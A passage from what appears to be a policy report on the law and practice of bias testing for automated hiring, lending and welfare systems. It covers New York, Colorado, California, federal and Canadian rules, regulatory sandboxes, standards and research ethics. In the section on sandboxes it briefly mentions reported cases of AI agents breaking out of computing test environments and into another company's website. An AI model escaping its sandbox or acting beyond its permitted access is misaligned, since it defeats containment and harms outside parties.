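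The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a tougher approach to consumer and worker protection in general under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. More employers may publish audits as a result, but better enforcement alone would not fix the measure for scores.

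### Colorado gives up the duty to look for discrimination

Colorado passed a law on biased decision systems in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), the law would have required users of AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination from 30 June 2026. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The requirements dropped from the old law include impact assessments, risk management policies and reports to the Attorney General about risks of discrimination, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*.

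The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending, housing and public benefits. It does not require bias testing. A company must tell people that it uses an automated system. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to ask for corrections and human review. The developer must give the company a description of the training data and of the system's "known" limitations and risks, so a developer that has never compared the system's results across groups has no known gap to report.

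Some pressure to test remains because people can still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws. A court must divide the fault between developer and user, and a contract can't shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. An employer therefore has a reason to ask a vendor for test results before buying. It may also have a reason not to record the results of its own tests, since they could help a claimant. DLA Piper advises New York employers to consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which keeps claimants from obtaining the findings.

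The bill covers only systems that materially influence a decision, so it does not apply to a silent run, whereas the EU's rules seem to require consent for one. A live pilot is covered and requires the same notices as ordinary use. The bill also exempts technology for preventing fraud, so it might not cover a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check.

Details are still changing. In October the Attorney General's staff published revised draft rules, held a hearing and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional" violations. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks for 12 months to prepare. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, makes the opposite complaint, criticising the many exemptions and the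 fact that only the Attorney General can enforce the new rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

California encourages bias testing without requiring it. Its rules for automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. Businesses must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human. An employer is exempt if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The employer needs evidence of both, and a bias test is the obvious way to get it. Separate Californian employment rules, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination claim.

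### Governments that test their own systems

In April 2025 the White House's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Under the memorandum, a system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, such as their access to housing, credit or public services. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including tests before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

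The tests must reflect how the system is likely to perform in real use. An agency that rents a system and can't inspect the model may send it test cases and study the answers. The memorandum is less specific about bias than the 2024 version it replaced, which directed agencies to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. The new one calls for an assessment of effects on civil rights but doesn't specify a method, so an agency could test overall accuracy and discuss discrimination without measuring it. Limited pilots, where a biased system can first harm people, may go ahead without the full set of practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves and tracks them.

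Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2020, and the government amended it in 2025. A department first completes a questionnaire that places its system on one of four impact levels, from little or no effect on people to very high and perhaps irreversible effects. Before launch, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias. It must also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which assesses how the system may affect people of different sexes, ethnicities, ages and abilities.

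The directive requires more safeguards at higher impact levels, so a system that sorts visa applications would face more scrutiny than one that books appointments. From the second level up, outside experts review the system, and the department publishes their review or a plain summary. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. Canadians can read the impact assessments online, but departments don't have to publish error rates by group, which readers would need to check for bias. The directive doesn't apply to provinces or private companies.

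### Sandboxes that suspend the rules

The European and British sandboxes described in earlier sections leave most of the law in force. But American politicians have proposed letting companies ask the government to waive a rule during a test.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let a company apply to the White House's science office to have federal regulations that impede its AI product waived or modified. A waiver would last two years, with renewals allowed up to a total of ten. The company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them. Cruz presents the bill as a way to give entrepreneurs room to experiment within limits. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

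Section 10509 of the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, contains a narrower proposal to authorise AI test projects in financial services. A firm would propose an alternative way to comply, and the regulator could exempt it from the usual requirements. The Senate was still considering the draft in September 2026.

The case for waivers is reasonable. Many financial rules were written before AI systems advised customers or decided on loans. A firm can't learn how real customers react by testing in isolation, and a small firm may not risk a live pilot if a technical breach could bring a penalty. Regulators can also write better rules after watching a system in use. A waiver could even help directly with bias testing, by lifting the legal duties that may deter lenders from asking applicants about race, if a lender collects the data only to test its model.

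Nine civil rights, housing and consumer groups asked Senate leaders in September 2026 not to authorise firms "to experiment on people" without enforcement. The groups believe section 10509 would let a firm ignore a customer who says that a home valuation shows racial bias, stop collecting data on race and ethnicity for mortgages, or offer only expensive products in Black and Latino areas (Common Cause and others, 2026). They also believe a firm could escape enforcement even if evidence showed that it unlawfully refused Black applicants who were as creditworthy as White ones. They object, too, that reports to Congress could not name the firms taking part.

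These are the opponents' readings of a draft, and a sensible regulator would presumably refuse the last two requests. The draft's wide discretion is still a problem because applicants would depend on the regulator's good judgment. The mortgage example is the most worrying for bias testing. If a lender stops recording race while trying a new model, neither the lender nor the regulator can calculate gaps between racial groups, and the test may look successful because nobody could detect a failure.

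One argument in the letter is weaker. The groups cite cases in which AI models broke out of their test environments, and conclude that nobody can safely test AI where regulations are suspended. Those incidents involved computing sandboxes, not regulatory ones. A model that scores loan applications cannot break into another company's website, and keeping fair-lending law in force would not have contained the agents that did. The comparison fits better if a bank wants to test an agent that acts on its own.

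Groups can oppose the waivers and still support testing. In an earlier letter, a coalition of 78 organisations argued that companies should keep developing and using AI under existing consumer and civil rights law (PYMNTS, *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act*, 2026). The two sides could probably agree to waive paperwork, or rules that make it harder to collect data for a bias test, but they would not agree to waive the ban on discrimination itself. It's hard to see what a lender could usefully learn about fairness from waiving that ban.

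Utah already runs a scheme of this kind, in which companies test new technology under customised state oversight while officials study what rules might be necessary (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*). Under the 2024 law that created the scheme, the state can agree to reduce fines or give a company time to correct a violation. An agreement can limit the number of users and set out when the company must compensate them. It lasts up to a year and can be extended once. Utah can relax only its own rules, so a lender in the scheme would still have to follow federal law on credit discrimination.

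### What the technical standards ask a tester to do

Under Local Law 144, the auditor of the hiring tool above would have to calculate the 0.60 ratio. The law contains no guidance on how to find out why the ratio is so low or what to do next. Several technical standards cover those steps.

Under IEEE 7003, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in January 2025, the developer opens a "bias profile" before calculating anything and keeps this record up to date for as long as the system exists. The developer identifies everyone the system may affect, including people who never use it, and checks whether the data represent them. It then assesses the risks and records how it did so. For the hiring tool, the profile would show whether anyone had considered Black women as a group before the audit, and why the developer accepted or rejected particular data.

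ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 report from the two main international standards bodies, describes sources of bias in human thinking, data and engineering, and sets out ways to measure it, such as equal opportunity, equalised odds and statistical parity. If records show which of the rejected women were qualified, the tester would compare error rates as well as selection rates. The report doesn't recommend one measure over the others, which is unavoidable because they conflict.

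ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers how to treat bias in models that sort cases into classes or predict a number. The developer has to set out its requirements on bias, examine where the data came from, choose a remedy and test again. Remedies include the three types from the bias sandbox described earlier, and the results from that sandbox are a good reason to run the repeat test on clean or new data.

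In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 recommends that an organisation evaluate a system's fairness under conditions similar to those in which it will be used, and document the results. It also recommends involving people who did not build the system. Evaluations involving human subjects should meet the applicable rules for protecting them and represent the relevant population, according to the framework.

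None of these four documents sets a maximum gap, so a company that follows all of them must still decide whether 0.85 is acceptable. None of them is binding by itself, either. ISO/IEC TR 24027 is purely informative. TS 12791 and IEEE 7003 contain requirements, but only for organisations that choose to follow them or promise a customer that they will. A law can give companies a reason to follow such documents. Colorado's 2024 law would have given a company that followed NIST's framework a possible defence, but the repeal removed that incentive.

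### When a test becomes research on people

Losing benefits can harm someone as much as a bad drug. Yet a welfare office may need no approval to test a new model on claimants, while a hospital needs approval from an ethics committee to test a new drug.

In the United States, the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation count as research if they have that purpose. A live pilot is research if a university runs it to learn how reviewers in general respond to biased advice, but probably not if an employer runs it only to decide whether to buy the tool. Canada's national research ethics policy similarly exempts quality assurance and programme evaluation done purely for management purposes.

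The employer that does not publish its findings avoids the ethics review, even though rejected applicants face the same risk in both pilots. The rule can also discourage organisations from publishing bias tests, which others need to learn from.

The Common Rule also applies mainly to research that the federal government funds or conducts. In 2012, for example, Facebook changed the emotional content of the posts that 689,003 users saw, to study the effect on what those users posted. The journal that published the study in 2014 later expressed concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

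Welfare pilots have a separate exemption from the usual review. It covers research that a federal department conducts or supports to evaluate public benefit programmes, as long as the department lists the project publicly before it starts. Claimants who depend on their benefits may therefore have less protection than students who fill in a questionnaire.

### Consent, stopping rules and redress

Where the Common Rule applies, people normally have to consent to take part. A committee can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. A silent run would often qualify, as would many matched-case tests on employers, because telling them about a fictitious CV in advance would spoil the test. A live pilot that could end someone's benefits would be unlikely to meet the minimal-risk condition. American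 law is more flexible here than EU law, which helps testers avoid the distortion that consent can cause.

People may object to a test even when it exposes them to nothing unusual. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Participants often disapproved of randomly assigning people to one of two policies, although they found it acceptable to impose either policy on everyone. A city that keeps its old screening for a random half of applicants, as Amsterdam could have done, should expect this reaction. It can reasonably reply that if it gave everyone the untested model, twice as many people would be exposed and the city would learn less.

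A live pilot also needs a rule for stopping early. Suppose a tester compares wrong rejections between two groups once a month for five months, and stops if the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. Each comparison can produce a false alarm, so a system with no bias has about a 14% chance of failing at some point. To bring this back to 5%, the tester would need a threshold of about 1.6% for each comparison.

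That stricter threshold suits a drug trial, where stopping too soon can deny patients an effective treatment, but in a bias test it lets a biased system run for longer. The tester can reasonably accept more false alarms if each one only means going back to the old process for a few weeks. Amsterdam's case complicates this, because the old process there was biased too. The organisation should choose the threshold before it sees any results, and give the decision to someone who didn't build the system.

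The Common Rule requires studies to provide for monitoring participants' safety where appropriate, but sets no threshold. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement on medical research, tells researchers to consider stopping when the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits. It also requires appropriate compensation and treatment for people harmed by research. Under the Common Rule, if a study involves more than minimal risk, researchers must tell participants whether any compensation is available, but they don't have to provide it.

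Harm from bias is especially hard to redress because it shows up in totals, not in individual files. In the hiring example, the tool rejected 82 of the 100 Black women. If it had selected them at the same rate as White men, 12 more would have gone forward, but nobody can say which 12. A right to appeal doesn't help a woman who has no reason to think she is one of them. The employer can partly solve this by having people review all 82 rejected applications. It has to plan for this by keeping the files and holding some interview places open until the results are in.

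### Affected groups and independent testers

Two international texts support most of these precautions. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 countries adopted in 2021, calls for broad testing, before market release, of systems that may threaten human rights, in real-world conditions if necessary. It also calls for an effective remedy against biased decisions and for the participation of affected groups. The OECD's AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, encourage governments to provide controlled environments for testing. They also state that people should be able to challenge a system's output, and that someone should be able to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Neither text is legally binding, so a rejected applicant can't sue an employer for ignoring them, but campaigners can cite them to governments that endorsed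 them.

Involving affected groups can change what a tester measures. Benefit recipients may know that a missing document usually means a chaotic month rather than fraud, which helps a tester judge whether the label is right. They may also object to the whole project, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, and an organisation that consults them only about details has already decided to disregard that objection. M-25-21 directs US federal agencies to seek feedback from users and the public, while private employers are usually only advised to do so.

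Auditor independence has the firmest legal basis in New York. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) defines an independent auditor as one capable of "objective and impartial judgment". Auditors can't have helped to develop or use the tool, and can't have a material financial interest in its continued use. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for unfavourable findings may lose business. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the law to illustrate further problems with what auditors can access, what evidence they need and how to interpret it. An auditor who receives only a spreadsheet of selections can correctly compute the ratio of 0.60 but can't find out whether the label, the training data or the cutoff caused it.
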